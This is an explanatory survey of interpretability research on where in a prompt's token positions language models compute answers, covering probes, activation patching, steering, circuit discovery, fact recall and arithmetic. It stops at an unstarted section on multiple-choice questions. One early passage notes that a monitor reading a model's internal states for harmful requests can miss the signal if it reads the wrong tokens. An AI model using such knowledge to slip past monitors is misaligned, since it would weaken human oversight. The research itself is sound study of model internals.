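# Where in the token sequence a language model computes its decisions

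## Token positions and how researchers locate a computation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. The text is split into a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture, which builds a separate internal state, a long list of numbers, for each token. So when a model answers a question, refuses a request or calls a tool, part of the computation behind the output may happen in the states of content words, part in the states of punctuation or formatting, and part in the state of the last token before the output begins. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks from their internal computations, have developed several ways to find where the computation happens.

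The location matters in practice because a monitor that checks a model's internal states for signs of a harmful request has to read them at particular tokens. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor can miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the same text if it reads the wrong tokens.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token position is a token's place in the sequence. The model looks up a starting vector for the token at each position and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward network to that vector. The running sum at one position is called the residual stream. A 28-layer model with a 40-token prompt produces 28 ×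 40 = 1,120 of these summed vectors, one for each layer at each position, and any of them could hold part of a decision.

The feed-forward network takes only its own position's state as input, which leaves attention as the only route between positions. Each attention block contains many attention heads. At position i, a head first computes a weight a(i, j) for every position j up to and including i; these weights sum to 1. It then adds a weighted mixture of the states at those positions to the residual stream at i:

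output at i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · x(j) · W

where x(j) is the state that the previous layer left at position j, and W is a matrix that the head learned in training.

Because of the condition j ≤ i, the state at a token cannot depend on anything after it. In "Tell me about Paris, Texas" and "Tell me about Paris, France", the states at "Paris" are identical in every layer, so the model can distinguish the two cities only at a later token. Information also moves in one direction through the layers. Once later positions have received the relevant information from an earlier one, changing the earlier state in a higher layer has no effect. *For What Reason?* (2026) reports this pattern in a LLaMA model, for sentences whose meaning depends on the word "so" or "yet". Replacing attention activations at that word in the early-to-middle layers, or at the final token in later middle layers, affected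 the output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. This step uses only the last position's final state, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the last prompt token's state as the only one from which the model can produce the next token. The model then adds the new token to the end of the sequence and repeats the process from that position.

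In a trivial sense, every decision happens at the last position, because everything that affects the next token must reach that position by the final layer. It is more informative to ask how much of the computation took place at earlier positions.

### The positions of a chat prompt

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a fixed format, the chat template, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such tokens as vocabulary entries with a structural but not a linguistic meaning. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) and *DUET* (2026) print the templates of Qwen and Llama models. In both families, the prompt ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

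Suppose the system text, which the developer writes, is "Answer in one word." and the user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" In a Qwen-style format, the sequence has these parts:

| Name | Tokens in the example | What the states there can draw on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System text | "Answer in one word." | The system text so far |
| Content tokens | "capital", "Peru" | The system text and the question so far |
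| Last instruction token | "?" | The whole request |
| Template tokens | End-of-turn marker, line break, start-of-turn marker, "assistant", line break | The whole request and the formatting so far |
| Final prompt position | The line break after "assistant" | The whole prompt |
| Reasoning (in some models) | "Peru's capital is Lima." | The prompt and the reasoning so far |
| Answer | "Lima" | Everything before it |

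The final prompt position is the last template token, and the model uses the state there to predict the first output token. Template tokens are useful to researchers because they are the same in every prompt. If two requests of equal length produce different states at the word "assistant", the difference must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

A model that reasons before it answers predicts the first token of its reasoning at the final prompt position, and the answer comes much later. Where the prompt ends depends on the template. One of the formats in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) ends the prompt with the tag that opens the reasoning.

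### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's internal states. To probe for harmfulness at the last instruction token, a researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, runs the model on each, and saves the state x at that token in one layer. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones. If the probe also does well on requests not used in the fitting, harmfulness is decodable at that position and layer.

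A full search needs a separate probe for every combination of layer and position, so researchers usually use rules of thumb to choose where to probe. Dimofte and colleagues sort these into three groups: probing a fixed position, such as the final input token; probing a position tied to the signal, such as the last token of a name; and probing many tokens, then combining their scores.

Their own experiment suggests that choosing the right token position matters more than choosing the right layer. Two models navigated small grid mazes, and the researchers used probes to predict each model's next move from its internal states during its written reasoning. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. The researchers also converted each state into probabilities over the vocabulary and ranked positions by how much probability went to direction words. At every layer, probes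 at the top-ranked positions scored 0.12 to 0.16 higher than probes at random positions, where guessing would score 0.25. For the second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the gap reached 0.25.

Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between states and labels, and that the model may not use the information at all. A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself from other information in the state. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something and see what happens.

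### Changing a state: patching, blocking and steering

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal states.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
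3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one chosen state with its saved counterpart from the first run, and let the rest of the network carry on from there.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten state carried information about the landmark. Repeating the third run for each position and layer shows where the model stores that information.

The recovery score turns each result into a number:

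recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a measure of the output, commonly the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If this difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching the last token of the landmark's name brings it to 1.5, the score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. This one state therefore restored three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration, though scores can also fall below 0 or overshoot 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) applies the same fraction to the logit of the clean answer and calls it faithfulness, a word that other papers use for quite different measures.

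Patching clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the output. Researchers can also patch corrupted states into the clean run, which tests whether the clean states are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with an invented mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Patching from clean to corrupted identifies only the neuron, because restoring one of the two words is not enough, while the neuron's clean output already includes the results of every earlier step. Patching from corrupted to clean identifies the words and the head as well.

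A high recovery score at a late position shows that the information had arrived there, but the model may have computed it somewhere else.

Redundancy can make important positions look unimportant. If two positions each hold a sufficient copy of some fact, corrupting only one of them changes nothing. Some models also contain backup heads that take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the loss.

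Attention blocking cuts a connection between positions without editing the states themselves. The researcher picks a receiving position and an earlier source position, masks the attention from one to the other in chosen layers, and measures how much performance drops. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applies this method to a model with two layers and one head per layer. The model completes sequences of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Masking the second layer's link from the closing position to the matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014. When the researchers used patching at the closing bracket, the recovery rate was 0 just before the second layer's attention and 1 just after it. Researchers can therefore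 use blocking to find where information came from and patching to find when it arrived.

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the model's states while it runs. A common method computes this steering vector by taking the average state over examples that show some behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. The researcher chooses the layer, the positions and the dose, which is how much of the vector to add. *U-Space* (2026) sets the dose as a fraction of the state's length, so that one setting gives a comparable push at different positions.

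Steering one position can fail to control the output because later positions can still get the original information from other positions. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering the rhyme of a couplet worked somewhat better at the last word of the first line than at the line break after it. The paper conjectures that when the line break was steered, later positions still drew directly on the unsteered word. The best place to read a property may also differ from the best place to steer it. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), probes for emotion worked best at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 19. By layer 23, the target emotion word was already among the model's leading candidates for output, and the paper takes this as the reason that steering at later layers came too late.

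### Decodable, causally effective, committed

Saying that a model's decision is at a particular token position can mean at least three things. The decision is decodable at that position if a probe can read it from the model's internal state there. That state is causally effective if changing it alters the output. The decision is committed by some point in the text if continuations sampled from that point almost never reverse it.

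Testing for commitment requires no access to internal states. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning at a chosen fraction of its length, lets the model write the rest again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. Another test uses less compute by cutting the reasoning and forcing an immediate answer, but it doesn't measure commitment in this sense. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the probability that an answer forced now is correct from the probability that the eventual answer will be correct, since further reasoning can improve or spoil the current answer. It uses "commitment" differently, to refer to the first probability. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether an answer is available from whether it has become stable.

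Suppose a model is reasoning through a question with options A to D. After five sentences, a probe decodes B from the current state, and the model answers B if forced to answer. But of 20 continuations sampled from that point, 11 end in B and 9 in D, so the choice of B is decodable but not committed. Now suppose that all 20 end in B, and that replacing the current state with the corresponding one from a run that favoured D still leaves the answer at B, because later tokens can also draw on the words "so B looks right" earlier in the text. The choice is now decodable and committed, but this state is not causally effective on its own.

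Experiments have found each of these gaps. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced gpt-oss-20b to answer at successive points in its reasoning. They found intermediate guesses that the model later dropped, with an average likelihood of 0.69. Wong and colleagues could read the winning option from the state right after a list of options, but patching that information there had a negligible effect on the answer.

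The bracket model gives the clearest case, because its designers know exactly which quantities the task involves. Probes recovered nesting depth on its harder variants with a correlation of 0.67, and erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. However, further interventions indicated that depth and distance information helps determine where the model attends, so the model appears to use depth information even though it stays accurate without those directions. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger models show the same split between what probes can recover and what the model needs.

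### How the choice of prompts and metric moves the location

Patching locates only the parts of a computation that differ between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it represents the landmark. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates the part that determines which attribute the model looks up. These comparisons can point to different tokens in the same sentence.

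Earlier work corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, and found that factual recall depends on a band of early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda tested how much this kind of result changes when the prompt is corrupted by swapping in a different subject instead. They compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the measured effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was barely visible with swapped subjects, and across settings it was two to five times lower than with noise.

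They suspect that noise pushes the model into conditions that didn't occur in training. A separate test supports this. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. On intact prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one, so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

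The metric changes the map too, and along the axis that matters most for token positions. Zhang and Nanda summed the patching effects over all layers and divided the total at the last token of the subject by the total at the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio when measuring probability | Ratio when measuring logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

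In the bottom row, the last subject token comes out ahead on one metric and behind on the other, even though the model and prompts are the same. Such disagreements arise mainly because probability depends exponentially on logits. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. Probability therefore exaggerates the effect of whichever state makes one answer overtake the others.

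The logit difference is the preferred metric in both papers, but it too has a weakness, because a patch can raise the recovery score just by breaking the model. In the numerical example above, the clean run scored 3 and the corrupted run −3, so a patch that left "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely would bring the difference to 0 and the recovery score to 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits to catch this.

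Even the choice of which word to corrupt matters. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in sentences like the one above, patching missed most of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly every variant of patching found all three. A claim that a model computes a decision at a certain token is much stronger if it holds across several contrasts and more than one metric.

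### Circuits that keep positions apart

The methods so far examine one state or one connection at a time. Circuit discovery is more ambitious: it looks for the smallest set of model components and connections that carries out a task. Automatic versions score every connection by its estimated effect on the output. Edge attribution patching, a widely used one, avoids running a separate patch for each connection by using a linear approximation:

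score ≈ (z* − z) · gradient

Here z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt, z* is its output on the contrasting prompt, and the gradient shows how sensitive the output measure is to the receiving component's input.

These automatic methods usually add up a connection's scores over all positions before ranking it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this goes wrong. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at the next, its total is 0 and it ranks last, although it has the largest effect. And a connection that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, for a total of 3, so minor contributors outrank a specialised one.

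Both problems are fairly common. Haklay and colleagues listed the top 1 percent of connections in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. When they let positive and negative scores cancel across positions, 17.1 percent of the list changed, compared with 3.9 percent when they only changed the data sample. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5 and 3.6 percent.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, gives every component its own node at each position and scores each node separately. It also scores connections between positions, which the older formula cannot do because it applies only when the sender and receiver are at the same token. An attention head uses a query from the receiving position and keys from earlier positions to compute attention weights, and the values from those earlier positions are the content it moves. The method replaces one of these vectors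 at one position with its counterpart from the contrasting prompt, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient.

Analyzing each token position separately is difficult when prompts differ in length, because the seventh token of one prompt need not play the same role as the seventh token of another. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, which divides each prompt into spans according to their role. In prompts like "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" fills the subject span, and in another prompt the longer "Black Plague" fills it. A language model can draft the schema. The drafts improved when the researchers also marked which tokens most influenced the model under study, and the resulting circuits then performed about as well as circuits from human-designed schemas.

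In tests on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the full model's output with far fewer connections than position-blind ones, and the difference was orders of magnitude on the date task. The spans may need to be quite fine. On the date task, the human schema and the better automatic one both split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, while a schema that kept all four digits together gave worse small circuits but better large ones. Researchers have no agreed standard for a good schema. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so sentences with the same parts in a different order need a separate analysis.

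## Recalling a fact and doing arithmetic: work at the subject and work at the last token

A language model can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" and "42 + 20 + 15 =" with "77". It predicts both answers from its state at the last token of the prompt. To recall a fact, a model usually does part of the work several tokens earlier, at the name of the subject. Llama-3-8B needs to do little at the earlier tokens when it adds three numbers, beyond storing each number until it gathers them at the last token.

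### Causal tracing finds an early site and a late site

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They used a form of activation patching they named causal tracing. For each of 1,000 factual statements, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean state at a time.

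Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss, although the subject itself stayed corrupted. Restoring states at the prompt's last token in the top layers also had strong effects, which was expected because the model computes its prediction there. The strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a new finding.

The researchers then restored the output of only one kind of component at a time. At the early site, restoring feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the late site. They also tried restoring clean states while keeping the feed-forward networks at the subject's last token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The middle feed-forward networks therefore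 seem to turn the identity of the subject into information more useful for the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these networks add remembered properties of the subject to its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Both sites also appear in other models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar pattern in GPT-J, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in all four models it traced. The exact layer is less certain, because the peak in GPT-2 XL almost disappeared when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise.

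### Why the last token of the name

In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token of a name is the first position that has access to the whole name, so it is a natural place for the model to look up facts about the subject.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside words, because a tokenizer often splits a word into pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token and split them, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then compared the model's state at the last piece with its state for the intact word. The two states matched well for some splits and poorly for others, such as "error" split into "err" and "or".

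"Po-or" and "err-or" end in the same piece, so any difference at that piece must have come from the earlier one through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) from the successful word into the failed one closed 53 percent of the gap between them. The feed-forward network then combined this signal with the piece's own vector. For words of up to six pieces, the model still combined the pieces at the last one, with the pieces in between passing information along. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, although some took 1 to 5 layers and others 5 to 10.

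Their method needs an intact single-token version for comparison, so it cannot test rare names, which many factual prompts are about. Names may work similarly, though. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports a strong attention effect at the subject's last token in GPT-J's earliest layers, and attributes it to the model recognising the name and joining its parts.

Left-to-right attention may not fully explain why the early site is at the last token of the name. Two of the models in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and can attend in both directions. Any token of the name could in principle gather information from the whole name, but the early site was still at the last one. Dream may show this pattern because its training started from the weights of Qwen, a left-to-right model.

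### Enrichment and extraction

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing one feed-forward layer so that GPT-2 XL gave a new answer for a chosen subject. But later experiments also changed facts by editing weights where causal tracing had not located them. Because of this discrepancy, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* how a stored fact gets from the weights to the output. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

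The first experiments blocked attention. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Stopping it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and the critical layers were lower. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the last token therefore receives information about the relation before the relevant information about Beats Music. This order also held for prompts that put the relation before the subject.

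To see what the subject's state contains, the researchers next applied the unembedding matrix to states from intermediate layers as if they came from the final layer, a technique called the logit lens. At the end of "Iron Man", the leading tokens in GPT-2's layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each of a set of subjects and measured what share of the state's top 50 tokens were among those words. The share approached 50 percent at the subject's last token and was much lower at other positions. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates reduced it by about 88 percent, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent.

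Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment. It gives the model a wide range of facts about the subject but doesn't select the one needed to complete the prompt. An attention layer extracts the eventual answer when it makes that answer the top token in its update to the last position. On average, the answer ranked only around 1,000th in the subject's state when this happened. At least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2 percent of prompts, and feed-forward networks at the last token promoted it in the same way for 31.3 percent. When the researchers gave the attention layers an unenriched version of the subject, taken from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half.

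So even though the subject's last token holds much of the relevant knowledge, "Apple" becomes the leading candidate only at the end of the prompt. A probe on the subject's state might well find that Beats Music is related to Apple, but the same state would also support answers about headphones or music. However, the logit lens only approximates what a state contains, especially in early layers.

### Two routes to a newly learned fact

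Patching and blocking can't easily show whether the last token can also retrieve facts by itself. Overwriting its state removes whatever information earlier layers brought there, which makes it hard to distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping weights instead of states. They fine-tuned a model on new facts, then used the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others.

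Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Zendaya co-starred with Timothée Chalamet in some film. If the fine-tuned weights are used only at "Zendaya", the weights used at later tokens don't contain the new fact, so a correct answer would show that the state at the name already includes it. If the fine-tuned weights are used only at the last token, the state at "Zendaya" cannot include the fact, so a correct answer must come from recall at the last token.

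Both routes worked to some degree. The researchers tested Llama 3, Gemma 1.1, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, mainly on invented film facts, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens. With fine-tuned weights at both the name and the last token, accuracy was nearly as high as in the fully fine-tuned model. With fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places, accuracy was close to zero. For some models and sentence types, using them at just one of the two places was enough.

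Recall at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The early work on causal tracing and enrichment used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so it may understate how much newer models can do at the last token. GPT-2 XL also did fairly well with fine-tuned weights at every token except the last. Nief and colleagues suspect that the model can extract the fact at tokens between the name and the end and pass it on, but they did not test this.

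These results also differ from those of Geva and colleagues on which components matter most. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the recall at the last token came from late feed-forward networks together with the matrix that writes attention's output into the residual stream. The rest of attention still needed information about the form of the task, but not about the particular fact. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a model may recall facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning differently from facts it saw many times in its original training. On real Wikipedia articles about recent films, each route alone was weaker, but the two together still came close to full performance.

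### Adding three numbers at the last token

Arithmetic could work similarly. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the model could compute 62 at "20", keep it there, and add 15 later. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B needs such intermediate results. They used sums with operands from 0 to 100 and answers below 1,000, so that each number was a single token and the model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The three-number prompt ends with a space after the equals sign, so the last token has no content of its own.

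Their approach was to remove as much of the model's computation as possible while keeping its answers right. It relies on two techniques.

Context-aware mean ablation makes tokens "wait". It replaces a token's state after a given number of layers with an average:

replacement state at token t = average state at t over prompts that have the same token at t

For "20" in the example, the researchers average the states at "20" over many prompts, such as "7 + 20" and "63 + 20". The average preserves the information that the token is 20 and follows a plus sign, but it contains no information about 42, so any partial sum the model had computed at "20" is lost.

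Attention-based peeking controls which tokens can attend to which in a given layer. In this experiment, the last token can attend to every token, while each of the others can attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the sequence. The marker stays available because blocking attention to it ruins the model's performance for unrelated reasons.

For A+B+C, the search went as follows:

1. Make all tokens wait for more and more layers. Accuracy stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers, numbered 0 to 14, and collapsed with 16.
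2. From layer 15 on, stop every token except the last from receiving information from other tokens. Accuracy did not fall.
3. Shorten the period in which the last token can look at the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

In the remaining 15 layers, computation continued only at the last token. This cut-down model still correctly answered 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model got right. The token "20" could not have passed on a partial sum of 62 at any stage, so the model does not need a partial sum at that token.

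The early layers still do useful work while the tokens wait. The researchers tried four simpler ways to make them wait, including copying each token's starting vector straight to layer 15 and processing each token in isolation, and all four scored zero. The researchers suggest that the early layers do general work, such as recognising numbers and the form of the task, and that the simpler methods either skip this work or produce states the model never normally encounters.

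Layers 15 and 16 also mattered in further tests on the full model. Cutting the last token's attention to other tokens in layer 15 alone greatly lowered accuracy on every type of sum, and cutting it in layer 16 lowered accuracy on all but two types. Removing 59 of the two layers' 64 attention heads left accuracy on A+B+C at 98.8 percent. In the cut-down model, three of the important heads attended to the first, second and third number respectively. The logit lens showed the right answer among the top three tokens only from around layer 24, well after the transfer.

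### Where the result weakens

The researchers chose the waiting and transfer layers for A+B+C in Llama-3-8B, then applied the same setting to other sums and to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Sum | Llama-3-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3-8B: retained accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy of full model | Llama-3.1-8B: retained accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
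| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The lowest figure is for A−B+C in Llama-3-8B, but the full model gets only 29.6 percent of these sums right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model has no consistent way of solving them, which would leave little for a cut-down version to preserve. Results from Llama-3.1-8B support this reading, since that model solves A−B+C reliably and keeps nearly all of its accuracy after the cuts. The explanation fits multiplication less well, because Llama-3-8B gets 93.7 percent of products right, yet the cut-down model keeps only 71 percent of those.

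Wording makes an even larger difference. The cut-down Llama-3-8B kept all of its accuracy on "The sum of A and B is" and at least 90 percent when the prompt phrased the problem as an instruction. It failed almost completely on word problems about John's and Jane's cookies, with a retained accuracy of 0.005 for addition and 0.020 for subtraction, and on short Python programs, with 0.001 and 0.020. The full model solved more than 99 percent of both kinds. Tracking who has which cookies, or which variable holds which number, evidently requires moving information between tokens in ways these cuts prevent. The experiment doesn't show whether the full model also does some of the arithmetic at earlier tokens in these problems.

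The results were less clear for two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their accuracy fell sharply with more than about 11 waiting layers, and they needed a longer transfer period than Llama. The researchers used 9 waiting layers for both, followed by 7 transfer layers for Pythia and 8 for GPT-J. With these settings, the models retained between 44 and 79 percent of their already low accuracy on two-number sums. The method also requires each number to be a single token, so the researchers could not test Qwen and Gemma models, which split numbers into digits.

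Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar route in GPT-NeoX-20B by applying a different method, the logit lens, to the last token after each attention block and each feed-forward network. Numbers from the prompt appeared there after attention in the middle layers, at around layer 21 on average, while the correct result for larger sums emerged only around layers 35 to 40 of 44. Swapping in attention outputs from a different sum confirmed that the earlier-to-middle layers bring in information the answer depends on. The study examined only the last token, so it can't rule out useful work at other tokens. The model was also at most 12 percent accurate with three numbers, which limits the comparison with Llama.

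### Facts that require two steps

The closest factual counterpart to A+B+C is a two-hop question. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must first find John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such questions in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the words "performer of", because it might have answered those by simple association.

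The states were read with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity (John Lennon in the example) was readable at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") in 46 percent of cases, and first appeared at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer was readable at the end of the prompt in 74 percent of cases, from layer 13.5 on average. Attention blocking and readings at the last token placed the transfer between these two positions at around layer 10. Llama 3 8B therefore seems to resolve the bridge entity at an earlier token, in layers where it does not yet need to use the numbers when it adds.

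The timing also helps explain failures. In questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong despite knowing both facts separately, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9, about three layers later than in correct cases. Biran and colleagues reasoned that the second lookup starts too late, in layers that may lack the necessary knowledge. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a state from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token, so that it passes through the layers in between again. Across models and positions, this produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions. These figures count a success if any pair of layers worked, so they show what the model could do with better timing rather than what a practical method would achieve.

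*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same order. Evidence of the bridge entity had built up by layer 5 at the words for the first relation, and evidence of the final answer increased in higher layers at the words for the second.

Longer chains don't fit this sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the subject in layer 4.6 on average and the answer at the last token in layer 10.1. With four hops, the answer appeared at the last token in layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at the subject in layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model had to work out each entity in turn. Liu and colleagues propose that models recall many related entities at once, at several positions, and that attention later selects among them.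 Patchscopes readings from early layers are noisy, but the inversion persisted when they filtered out suspect outputs.

Models are also not very good at two-hop recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of various sizes on ordinary text and tested them on a simple two-hop question about birth years. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent accuracy. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the question removed most of their advantage over guessing. Without that text, every model scored at least 99.1 percent on the one-hop version.

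### What might explain the difference

Mamidanna and colleagues present their result as contradicting the pattern in two-hop recall. They suggest that training concentrates arithmetic at the last token, because a model that learns to predict the next token at every position gains little from preparing intermediate results for later use. This can't be the whole explanation, because factual recall develops under the same training. The explanation would work better if facts about a subject often help to predict the very next words. Having "Marvel" and "armor" available helps a model immediately after "Iron Man", but knowing 62 after "42 + 20" doesn't help it predict another plus sign, and 62 would be the wrong intermediate result if the next sign were "×". None of these experiments tests that idea.

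Depth may matter as well. A two-hop question requires two lookups in a row, and the model can start the second only when it has some version of the bridge entity. If it waited until layer 15 to begin, it might run out of suitable layers, as the back-patching results suggest. Adding three small numbers may not require two additions in sequence, because the model may be able to combine all three directly once they have reached the last token.

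The choice of prompts also limits where arithmetic can happen, because a bare sum has almost no tokens between the last number and the answer. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and placed meaningless dots between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent. Without dots, the logit lens showed the intermediate values in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots.

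The dots also causally affected the answers. When the researchers replaced the stored attention keys and values at 100 dots with those from a matching problem, the answer changed in 34.7 percent of cases, though it became the other problem's answer in only 6.4 percent. Filler before the question did not help on any of their tasks. Large models can therefore spread a calculation over several positions if those positions come after the information the calculation requires.

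Some of the apparent contradiction may come from the tests. Context-aware mean ablation removes the information a token's representation has gained from its particular neighbours, but keeps everything that follows from the token's own identity. If the model recalls facts from a one-token name, the ablation would keep those facts, and the recall would count as "waiting". A partial sum of 42 and 20 would be removed, because it depends on two tokens. The ablation also shows only that the model doesn't need partial sums at earlier tokens, while Patchscopes shows that a bridge entity can be decoded there. Llama-3-8B might still compute some partial sums that it doesn't need, and it might answer some two-hop questions without using the bridge entity that Patchscopes finds.

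## Choosing an answer and choosing its letter in multiple-choice questions

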